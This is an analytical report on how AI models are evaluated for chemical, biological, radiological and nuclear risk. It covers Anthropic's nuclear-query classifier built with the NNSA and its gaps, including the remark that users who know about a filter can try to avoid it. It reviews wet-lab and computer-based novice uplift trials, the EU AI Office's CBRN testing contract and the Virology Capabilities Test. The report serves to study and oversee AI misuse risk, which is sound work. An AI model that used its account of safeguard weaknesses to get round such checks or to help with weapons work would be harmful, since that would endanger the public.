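When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic already had a second check that summarises several flagged conversations together, and this extra context allowed it to correctly identify them as harmless. The company did not publish how many conversations the classifier flagged or how many of those were harmful, so outsiders cannot apply the formula above.

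The classifier also flagged harmful prompts from some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test because the red-teamers did not write their prompts to test the classifier. But Anthropic did not report how many of their prompts it missed, and people who know about a filter can try to avoid it.

Partial monitoring also limits the classifier's benefit. If Anthropic monitored a tenth of its traffic, for example, even a perfect classifier would catch only about one in ten harmful conversations. Someone trying to build a weapon would need many conversations, which gives the company more chances to notice. But these chances are not independent, because a user who finds an innocent-looking way to ask will probably keep using it.

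### Is there anything to catch?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as security theatre. Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

Khlaaf is probably right that Claude cannot repeat a secret design it has never seen. But a model could help by finding, explaining and combining public information, and WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan* points out that the basic science is 80 years old. The classifier is also meant to detect people seeking a weapon, and knowing about them would be useful even if the model's answers were poor.

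The same article notes that North Korea built nuclear weapons without a chatbot, which is a better reason to doubt that one would change much. A state can hire physicists, and a terrorist group still needs fissile material. The agency's red-teamers can best judge how much Claude could help in cases between these two, but their findings are secret.

### Who paid

Anthropic's account includes no costs, and neither NNSA nor the Department of Energy seems to have announced a budget for the work. The public paid for the red-teamers' time and the national laboratories' help. Wendin Smith, the official who spoke for the agency in 2024, was in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, so the salaries probably came from that office's general budget.

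The secure servers may have added little, because the Department of Energy already had Amazon servers for top secret information, according to *Anthropic Has a Plan*. NNSA (2026) announced another cloud system in June, also built with Amazon, for information classified up to Secret Restricted Data. Such a system might make later tests easier, but it is a general computing cost for the agency, not an AI testing cost.

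Anthropic presumably paid its own staff to build the classifier and pays to run it. It also has to handle the classifier's alarms, and false alarms add to that work. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a deal worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but that was for military uses of AI, so it should not count as spending on nuclear safeguards.

### Whether other companies use it

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar safeguards with the agency. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily do so. It is unclear whether any have built them.

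The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a group meant to develop a shared understanding of threat models, tests and safeguards. The group's work is useful preparation, but a company can take part without running a classifier.

Wider adoption would still leave out open-weight models, which people can run without a classifier.

### The dispute of 2026

On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hours later, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the company be labelled a supply chain risk.

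The order directly affected the nuclear laboratories. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and employs nearly 10,000 people (Axios, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, 2026). A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The spokesperson did not say what would happen to the classifier or the red-teaming.

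Anthropic sued on 9 March, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists the Department of Energy among the defendants. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order. According to Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Anthropic's lawyer told Lin at a hearing on 30 July that most agencies had continued to work with the company and that two, which the lawyer did not identify, had paused contracts. The government's lawyer described several agencies' work with Anthropic as pilot projects that were due to end in August anyway.

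Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in late August and called the Pentagon's label "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge also ordered the administration to lift its restrictions on the company's technology, according to Lee (2026) in *Anthropic wins key ruling as judge voids Pentagon blacklist*. In July, a second case about a similar label under a different law was still before an appeals court in Washington.

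The ruling removed an obstacle to the partnership, but neither side appears to have said whether the partnership ever stopped or, if it did, whether it resumed. CAISSI was testing Anthropic's models in July, so the dispute did not end all government testing of Claude. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, released later in 2026, Anthropic summarises its findings on chemical and biological weapons but not on nuclear ones. It may have left out nuclear results because they are classified or because it considers the risk lower.

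If Anthropic and the agency stopped working together, Anthropic could keep using the classifier without the agency's permission, because it runs the classifier on its own servers and already has the indicators. Without the agency, though, it could not get new indicators or test whether a more capable model had learned something dangerous.

### Radiological risk

There seems to be much less public research on radiological weapons. Smith said in 2024 that the government needed to test whether AI could produce answers that posed "nuclear or radiological risks", but the classifier the partnership produced is for nuclear weapons. The joint testing task force seems to have published nothing on the subject, and the homeland security review left it to a classified report.

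The most substantial public evidence is Amazon's planning trial, in which only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The result is a good reason to run another trial, though a single trial is a weak basis for ranking the threats.

The Frontier Model Forum's group on nuclear risk raises a different danger, that someone might use AI to help attack a site that handles radioactive or nuclear material. Such an attacker would not need to build or ask about a nuclear weapon, so a classifier trained on signs of weapons development might miss the conversation.

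A company can test for radiological risk, as Amazon did, without learning how a nuclear weapon works, because hospitals and factories use radioactive sources and much of the knowledge about handling them is public. Secrecy is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of published research. The government's experts could still help by judging whether a plan to obtain radioactive material would succeed.

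## Los Alamos and the laboratory trials of novices

The nuclear agency that worked with Anthropic also oversees Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons but also employs biologists. In July 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced that they would test whether a chatbot could help people with practical laboratory work. The team published a pilot study of ten novices in December 2025. Two months later Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published its privately funded trial of 153 novices.

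These two studies provide most of the public evidence on what novices can do in a wet lab with AI, since AISI has published only two sentences about its own studies.

### Why Los Alamos tested people at a bench

Earlier studies had mostly asked people to write plans or instructions. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) reported that GPT-4 had given "a mild uplift" in such written tests. OpenAI (2024) explained that written tests were not enough because a person may know which measurement an experiment needs, and even write out the steps, but still be unable to take it properly with a real sample.

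OpenAI could also test GPT-4o's new ability to handle pictures and speech, which let a novice point a camera at the equipment and ask what to do next. Both partners linked the project to Biden's 2023 executive order. Los Alamos had already set up its own group to study AI risks.

The published study was narrower than the plan. OpenAI had said it would test experts as well as novices, but the pilot included only novices, and no results for experts appear to be public. The team also dropped pictures and speech, because early volunteers found the voice and video distracting and read the text instead. In addition, the model's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The team switched to ChatGPT o1, a text model that works through a problem before it answers, and encouraged participants to use its "deep research" mode. This seemed to fix the red-button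 error, though participants complained that the long answers slowed them down.

Public money paid for the pilot through a fellowship for the lead author and the Laboratory Directed Research and Development programme, which Los Alamos uses to fund research of its own choosing. Romero-Severson and colleagues do not give the cost. OpenAI provided the models and technical advice, and cited the Los Alamos work as a success when it later announced a wider partnership with the national laboratories. The laboratory had other dealings with the company whose product it was testing, though that is not evidence of bias.

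### Ten employees and a harmless task

The ten participants were Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The researchers randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. Everyone had three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, a standard exercise in molecular biology. The participants worked separately while observers watched. Anyone who failed could try once more, and an expert gave brief guidance to people who were stuck.

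On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI passed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. Most failures came on the second day, when two of the five participants with AI and three of the four remaining control participants failed.

The paper's account of the second attempt does not add up. It says one more person in the control group succeeded, which would make two of five, but then gives the total as three of five. The participant-by-participant results suggest an explanation. Two more control participants passed every day on the second try, but a laboratory test found the insulin precursor in only one of their samples. One person with AI also passed every day without making any detectable product. The comparison therefore depends on what counts as success:

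| Measure | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all three days, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Same, with the product confirmed | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Passed all three days, within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Same, with the product confirmed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The paper's methods section defines success as a confirmed product. By that definition, the AI group had only one more successful participant, both on the first attempt and overall.

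### What three against one can show

Even the more impressive first-attempt result proves very little. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, shows why. Suppose AI made no difference, so that the same four people would have succeeded whichever group they were in. The only question is how the random assignment happened to divide them. There are 210 ways to pick four people out of ten, and the chance that *k* of the four were in the AI group is

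C(5, *k*) × C(5, 4 − *k*) / 210

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*.

| Successes with AI | Successes without AI | Ways | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 2% |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | 24% |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 48% |
| 1 | 3 | 50 | 24% |
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 2% |

The two-sided p-value is the share of the 210 ways that give a result at least as lopsided as the real one, in either direction. That is 110 of 210, or 0.52. So a chatbot that made no difference would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

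With five people in each group, only a result of 4–0, 5–0 or 5–1 would have passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The researchers would have needed at least 23 people per group, by the usual formula, to reliably detect a true difference between 60% and 20%. They acknowledge this and call their results "consistent with" uplift, though the results would be about equally consistent with no uplift.

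### Five criteria for a good task

The pilot's more lasting contribution is probably its advice on choosing a task, for which Romero-Severson and colleagues list five criteria in order of importance.

The task must be safe even when novices get it wrong. Harmless ingredients are not enough if they could mix them into something dangerous by mistake.

It must also be "resolving", which means that very few people can do it without AI. If most of the control group succeeds, AI has little room to improve the result. The Los Alamos task did not meet this requirement well. Three of five control participants eventually passed all three days, so even if everyone in the AI group had passed, their success rate would have been only 1.67 times as high. The experts' hints make it hard to say how difficult the task was.

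Third, the task must represent what someone in the chosen threat model would do, with the equipment that person would have. The AI model's bad advice about particular machines shows why equipment matters.

Fourth, researchers should be able to split the task into segments, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next. This shows where people go wrong and provides some information about every participant. The last criterion is objectivity, because a measured quantity is better evidence than an observer's note that the yield looked high.

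The researchers expect that finding a task that is both resolving and representative would take a huge number of trial runs. They suggest choosing a representative task and making it harder, for example by cutting the time allowed or mislabelling some samples. This would work, but it would change what the study measures. With mislabelled samples, the study would test whether AI helps people diagnose a planted fault that a real attacker may never meet.

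### Description or statistical power

Romero-Severson and colleagues would replace significance tests with detailed records of what participants do. They argue that people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation for such tests, and that success is too hard to measure. They point out that governments do not yet use these studies to make a single yes-or-no decision.

The pilot itself supports part of this. Nobody would have learned about the red button from a success rate, and that observation led the team to suggest a possible safeguard, in which models would decline to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment. (Such a safeguard would also annoy a lot of biology students.)

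Variation between people is the usual reason for running a larger randomised trial, because large groups even out differences in talent. Without a comparison that can rule out luck, a detailed record of how people used the AI can't establish whether it helped them.

Their rule for choosing a sample size is also weak. They suggest making the AI group about as large as one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. For a very determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 people. They reason that researchers want to catch uplift that happens about 1% of the time, but it isn't clear why those two percentages should be the same. Even if they are, 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred event (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A 95% chance would take about 300 people.

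Their proposal for what to do next is better. They want a consortium to run one or a few large laboratory studies to find out exactly where AI helps. The consortium would then use those findings to build a benchmark of video, text and sound that testers could run on every new model.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site had run the largest such study before the pilot came out. Its participants worked in a laboratory from late June to late August 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours each. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. However, 81% were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject, so they were not a cross-section of the public.

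The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use chatbots. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, both on the network and on each device. Four control participants admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

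Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. They had to work out which procedure to follow and pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. All five tasks used harmless stand-ins. Three of the tasks made up the core sequence, which models the main steps in making a virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

For the core sequence, which four people with AI and five without completed, Hong and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.759, which means that a useless chatbot would do at least this well about three-quarters of the time. The individual tasks, with success rates from Active Site's own summary, look a little better for AI:

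| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance (p = 0.059), and people with AI completed that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was significant, at 80% against 63%. But the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so a single significant result could be due to chance.

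The step-by-step record is more informative, as the Los Alamos team would have predicted. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further, but not to have helped many more of them finish in eight weeks. People with more time might finish, but the trial did not test this.

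The trial also shows a problem with the Los Alamos advice on difficulty. A task that almost nobody can do without AI is useful only if a fair number of people can do it with AI. Only 6.6% of the control group completed the core sequence, which met the Los Alamos standard, but almost nobody could complete it with AI either.

### The estimated ratio of 1.42

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the model gives an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1.

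This differs from the core result, in which the AI group did slightly worse, because the model assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related. Its estimate for a task with few successes therefore draws on data from tasks with many. Growing cells had the most data among the core tasks, and the AI group did well at it. For the core sequence, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's summary gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4, which appears to be this second interval, so the two documents may seem to conflict.

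The 1.42 is a reliable summary only to the extent that the tasks are alike. If AI gave good advice about cells and bad advice about DNA, the average does not describe either task well. The upper limit is more useful, because it suggests that the models of mid-2025 probably did not make a typical novice more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

The word "typical" is an important limit, because the same few people tended to succeed at everything. Four people in one group and five in the other both assembled DNA and produced the virus, compared with about two in each group if success at the two tasks had been unrelated. Governments presumably worry less about the average undergraduate than about an unusually able and persistent one, and nine successes are far too few to show how AI affects such people's results.

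### Who paid for it

Three private funders supported the trial: the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The forum's members include the companies whose models the participants used. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered their main outcome in advance, which makes it harder for anyone to distort the result.

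Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, put its cost at $1.9 million in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. That is about $12,400 per participant. One such trial would use nearly two-thirds of the $3 million ceiling that CAISSI's five contractors appear to share.

Righetti thinks staffing is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four staff more than a year, and few teams know how to run one. Most of the costs are fixed, so letting the same participants use another model is cheap. But comparing two models would require more participants, because each would need its own group.

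### Novices at a computer

The results are very different when novices work only at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave novices eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The headline figure of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, although the study describes it as a gain in accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase.

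Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On a virology test, for example, they scored 28%, against 22% for the experts and 5% for novices without AI. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison favors the novices.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25%. Many participants checked the models' answers, and some probably replaced right answers with wrong ones.

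AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, where novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, and they suspect that AI's main advantage on such a task is finding the right source. An omitted part of the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the result.

### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

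Participants in both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the studies' results must differ mainly because of the tasks and the people involved.

Scoring explains part of the difference between the computer and laboratory results. A novice at a computer gets credit for each correct answer, while a novice in the core sequence had to succeed at three long tasks in a row. Physical skill must also explain some of the difference. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells or a steady hand look like.

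People may also have used the AI badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded photographs, although the models could interpret them. But the people who used AI most did not do better at growing cells, so more use would not necessarily have helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more.

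Rodriguez and colleagues give the most specific explanation in their reanalysis, for which they read the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before the trial, the researchers had expected AI to help most with this task, raising the success rate from 59% to 86%. Instead, it was the only task on which the AI group did worse than the control group.

Participants first had to choose the right components and method, which they could do at a computer without manual skill. The original paper counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly because their orders included the right components. Many had also ordered wrong components and then used them. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who used the right components and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 people succeeded. The success rate for the practical part could therefore be as high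 as 41% (12 of 29).

If all 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials had received correct advice, and 41% of them had succeeded, the group's success rate would have been about 32% (25 people), compared with 18% in the control group. This is an optimistic guess, since the people who chose correctly may have been more careful workers. Still, it suggests that bad advice could have hidden a sizeable effect.

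These results also complicate the argument over tacit knowledge. Jia and colleagues doubt that inexperience offers much protection, and the cell results support them because more than half of the control group learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher or a chatbot. But at least half of the people who had everything right on paper still failed at the DNA task, so practical skill was a barrier there.

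### How far the 2025 results still apply

There appears to be no public repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models, and no public wet-lab trial with experienced biologists, although AI companies have tested experts on written work. The newest evidence therefore comes from tests of the models themselves. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the 2025 models' mistakes and handle badly written questions better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. The benchmark is closer to bench work than an exam is, but it does not test human novices.

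The control group's results should stay useful for longer than the AI group's, because what a beginner can do with search engines and videos changes slowly. A new trial could use the control results as a rough baseline. The AI group's results probably understate how much current models can help a novice, so the upper limit of 2.6 can't be assumed to hold for those models. The size of the understatement is unknown, because better advice doesn't improve a novice's manual skill.

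Forecasts are not a reliable guide to the results of these trials. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the 2025 result before they saw it. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the control group would complete the core sequence. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%. After learning the real figures, the forecasters expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat. They may have overcorrected, because they did not know how much of the failure came from mistakes that newer models would not make.

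They also lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the follow-up survey, the median rose to 0.7% when they imagined a new trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. A repeat trial could therefore change expert opinion more than the first did.

Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the cheaper benchmarks run in between. Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running, so running a separate trial for each would be impractical. The plan depends on developers tightening a model's safeguards after its release if a trial finds a problem, so it would not work for open-weight models.

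Trials with experts would be even more difficult. Experienced biologists are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when the work is new. The research would also need closer oversight, because a study of whether AI helps skilled people with dangerous work could itself produce dangerous results. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such studies now, with government AI institutes helping to arrange them.

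## The European Commission's contract for CBRN risk assessment

AISI and CAISI need companies' permission to test their models before release, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has the legal power to demand access. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which lets it evaluate the most capable ones and fine their developers. The Commission's AI Office does this work. In 2025 the office offered about €9 million for outside technical help, about a fifth of it for CBRN risk.

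### What companies have to do

The Act is strictest about general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. One such risk is that a model makes CBRN weapons easier to produce. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

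Under Article 55 of the Act, the developer of such a model has to test it, including by red-teaming, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. Most of the detail is in a code of practice from July 2025. Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that follow it can use it to show that they comply. The article requires the others to prove compliance another way.

The code's safety chapter names CBRN as one of four risks that companies must always assess, along with cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. A company first works out how its model might help someone carry out a CBRN attack. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with risk levels it defined in advance. If the risk is too high, it has to add safeguards or withhold the model. It also has to report to the AI Office. Independent outsiders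 must be allowed to test the model too, unless an exception applies, such as when the company can't find a qualified tester.

So a company that follows the code still decides how much risk is acceptable, and it judges most of its own results. These judgements can depend on fine distinctions. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon but, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The AI Office can check the reasoning in such a document, but it has to test the model, or hire someone who can, to find out whether the conclusions are true.

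### What the AI Office can demand

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether a company complies when the company's information is not enough to show this, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Commission's Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

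The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can demand the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and any level of access the company's employees have. With the weights, its evaluators could fine-tune a model, which AISI often cannot do. The Commission can also order a company to stop logging the tests, so that the company cannot record private questions.

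Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company broke the Act.

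The Commission might struggle to keep a test private if it fined a company because of that test. The company has a right to see the documents the Commission cites against it, with confidential parts removed, and a few of its outside lawyers and technical experts can see more. Internal Commission documents are exempt, but the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove its case. It is unclear how these rules would apply to test questions about weapons, which could be dangerous to disclose.

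### The 2025 tender

The Commission invited bids in spring 2025, as MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported, and set a deadline of 25 August. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). Five of the six lots each cover one kind of risk, and the sixth pays for software and cloud computing to test AI agents:

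| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber-attacks | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Social risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing agents | €1.08 million |

The lot values come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by someone who advises bidders on EU contracts. They are second-hand but probably right, because they add up to €9,080,000, the total given in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

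The Commission offered €1.8 million for the CBRN lot, but the winning bid may have been lower. The winners did not mention a price when they announced the award.

If the Commission pays the full amount over three years, the work will cost €600,000 a year. If CAISSI spent its whole ceiling, its contractors would earn about the same in dollars, but only the European firms have a list of tasks. €600,000 a year is not much for six organisations and four kinds of weapon. The entire CBRN lot is worth roughly what the Active Site trial cost. Although the Commission listed uplift studies among the services it might request, it would probably need extra money for a trial of that size.

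The CBRN lot did not go to a standard consultant who understood the paperwork better than the subject, which SamuelK had complained was the usual outcome for AI tenders worth millions.

### The consortium

On 3 February 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that does research on AI safety, announced that it would lead the CBRN work. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), describes the group as follows:

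| Organisation | Role | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Leader | AI safety research, red-teaming |
| SecureBio | Partner | Biological threats |
| SaferAI | Partner | AI governance, risk modelling |
| GovAI | Subcontractor | Threat modelling |
| Nemesys Insights | Subcontractor | CBRN threats |
| Equistamp | Subcontractor | Building tests |

The group looks strongest in biology. SecureBio (2026) plans to supply its existing tests, write new ones to fill gaps, measure how human experts score on them, and build software that makes the tests easier to run. Nemesys Insights, which worked on Amazon's planning trial, is the only member that FAR.AI describes as a specialist in all four kinds of weapon.

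None of the six is a nuclear weapons laboratory, so the consortium, like an AI company, would have trouble testing for secret knowledge of weapon design. France is the only EU country with nuclear weapons, and the Commission would probably need French help to test for this properly. The consortium can still study radiological risk and the parts of nuclear risk that don't depend on secrets.

SecureBio also has an order from CAISSI, so American and European officials are relying partly on the same specialists. That should make their results easier to compare, but a flaw in SecureBio's questions could mislead both.

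### From workshops to thresholds

The work is supposed to start with workshops in which the contractors and the AI Office develop risk scenarios, model each risk and set thresholds. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice says these will inform the later tests. The Commission can therefore decide which scores would be worrying before it sees any results.

An invented example shows how a risk model could lead to a threshold. Suppose a novice has to complete four stages to cause harm, with these chances of success:

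0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015

The novice succeeds 1.5% of the time. If a chatbot made the first stage certain, the overall chance would rise only to 2.5%. If it raised the third stage from 10% to 30%, the overall chance would triple to 4.5%. The Commission should therefore spend most of its testing budget on the third stage. If the workshop had decided that a tripling was unacceptable, the threshold would be a 30% success rate at that stage, provided AI did not help with the other stages.

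The chance of success at each stage is hard to estimate. There is little data on most stages, so experts at a workshop have to supply the estimates, and forecasters were badly wrong about the Active Site trial. Multiplying these chances also assumes that success at one stage doesn't make success at the next more likely. In the Active Site trial, the same few people tended to succeed at several tasks, so multiplying would have underestimated how many people completed them all. The method also requires converting a model's benchmark score into a person's chance of success.

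After the workshops, the contractors are to fit existing public tests into the framework and develop new ones that are private to the Commission. They will also write a standard procedure and a reporting template for assessing a model. If the Commission asks, they will red-team particular models or run other complex evaluations. Throughout the three years, they will brief officials on new models, new methods of eliciting their capabilities, incidents and safeguards.

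FAR.AI did not give dates for any of these tasks. Ten months after the announcement, no risk model, threshold or test result from the consortium seems to be public. Private tests would lose much of their value if the consortium published them, but publishing the thresholds would help companies plan their own testing and let outsiders judge whether the Commission had set them sensibly.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

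One of the ready-made tests is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. It measures whether a model can help when a laboratory experiment with viruses goes wrong. Each question describes a situation, often with a picture, and asks what happened or what to do next.

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, many of them at a scientific conference. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 of them wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio excluded general laboratory methods and a small amount of material it considered too hazardous, and removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web.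 Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image.

To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions from the areas they considered their specialities. The virologists could consult anything except AI models and colleagues, and scored 22.1% on average.

Specialists who fail nearly four-fifths of the questions in their own field sound incompetent, but the scoring is severe. Each question comes with between 4 and 10 statements, and people get credit only if they pick out all the true ones and none of the false ones. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting a question with *n* statements right is *q*ⁿ. With seven statements, a score of 22.1% means that

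*q* = 0.221^(1/7) ≈ 0.81

so the experts may have been right about four statements in five. The last column below applies the same rough calculation to the models' scores:

| | Score | Share of experts outperformed | Accuracy per statement, if each question had seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 22.1% | | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% | 87% |
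| o3 | 43.8% | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% | 91% |

GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as the average expert, but on this estimate it was only about ten points better on each statement. "Twice as good as a virologist" would therefore be a poor summary of the result, though the gap still matters because one wrong judgement can ruin an experiment.

The answer key is also just the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and it is unclear which was right. SecureBio thinks models do well because they have absorbed advice from across the field, while each virologist mainly knows the work of a few laboratories.

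### How useful the test still is

The first model to beat the median expert came out in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the test. By April 2026 SecureBio had found two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, that outscored every expert who had taken it. Open-weight models have been catching up. In November the company Reflection released Beam, which is among the best models on the text-only questions, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). (The report counts 279 questions in the full test, so Reflection may have used a different version.)

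Experts disagree about what such scores mean for security. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) argues that virologist chatbots increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because they could give hundreds of millions of people skills that only a few hundred top virologists used to have. That conclusion holds only if someone with a chatbot can do what a virologist can do. The novices in the Active Site trial used models of about the same generation and mostly could not. In its review of 2025, SecureBio itself called the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question. The VCT also covers standard techniques that researchers use every day, so a high score shows useful skill in virology but doesn't measure danger directly.

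The VCT has two further problems as a regulator's tool. First, the comparison with experts no longer separates the leading models from one another, though raw scores still can, because these models get nearly half the questions wrong. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that models had already come close to perfect scores on most other public biology tests. Second, the leading developers already use SecureBio's tests and cite them in their own documents, so the AI Office would learn little by rerunning the VCT on a model whose developer had reported the score honestly. It would learn more about developers that publish no scores, and it could check whether the others had run the test properly.

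Companies' own tests have meanwhile become more ambitious. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation OpenAI reported of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 could carry out alone. Unless the consortium's private tests also cover this kind of work, the AI Office will be checking companies with weaker tests than the companies use themselves.

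### Whether the testers are independent

Few organisations know enough about both AI and biological weapons to do this work, and AI companies also hire them. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for a week before OpenAI released it, and Nemesys Insights worked with Amazon. Both would now help the AI Office check companies such as OpenAI and Amazon.

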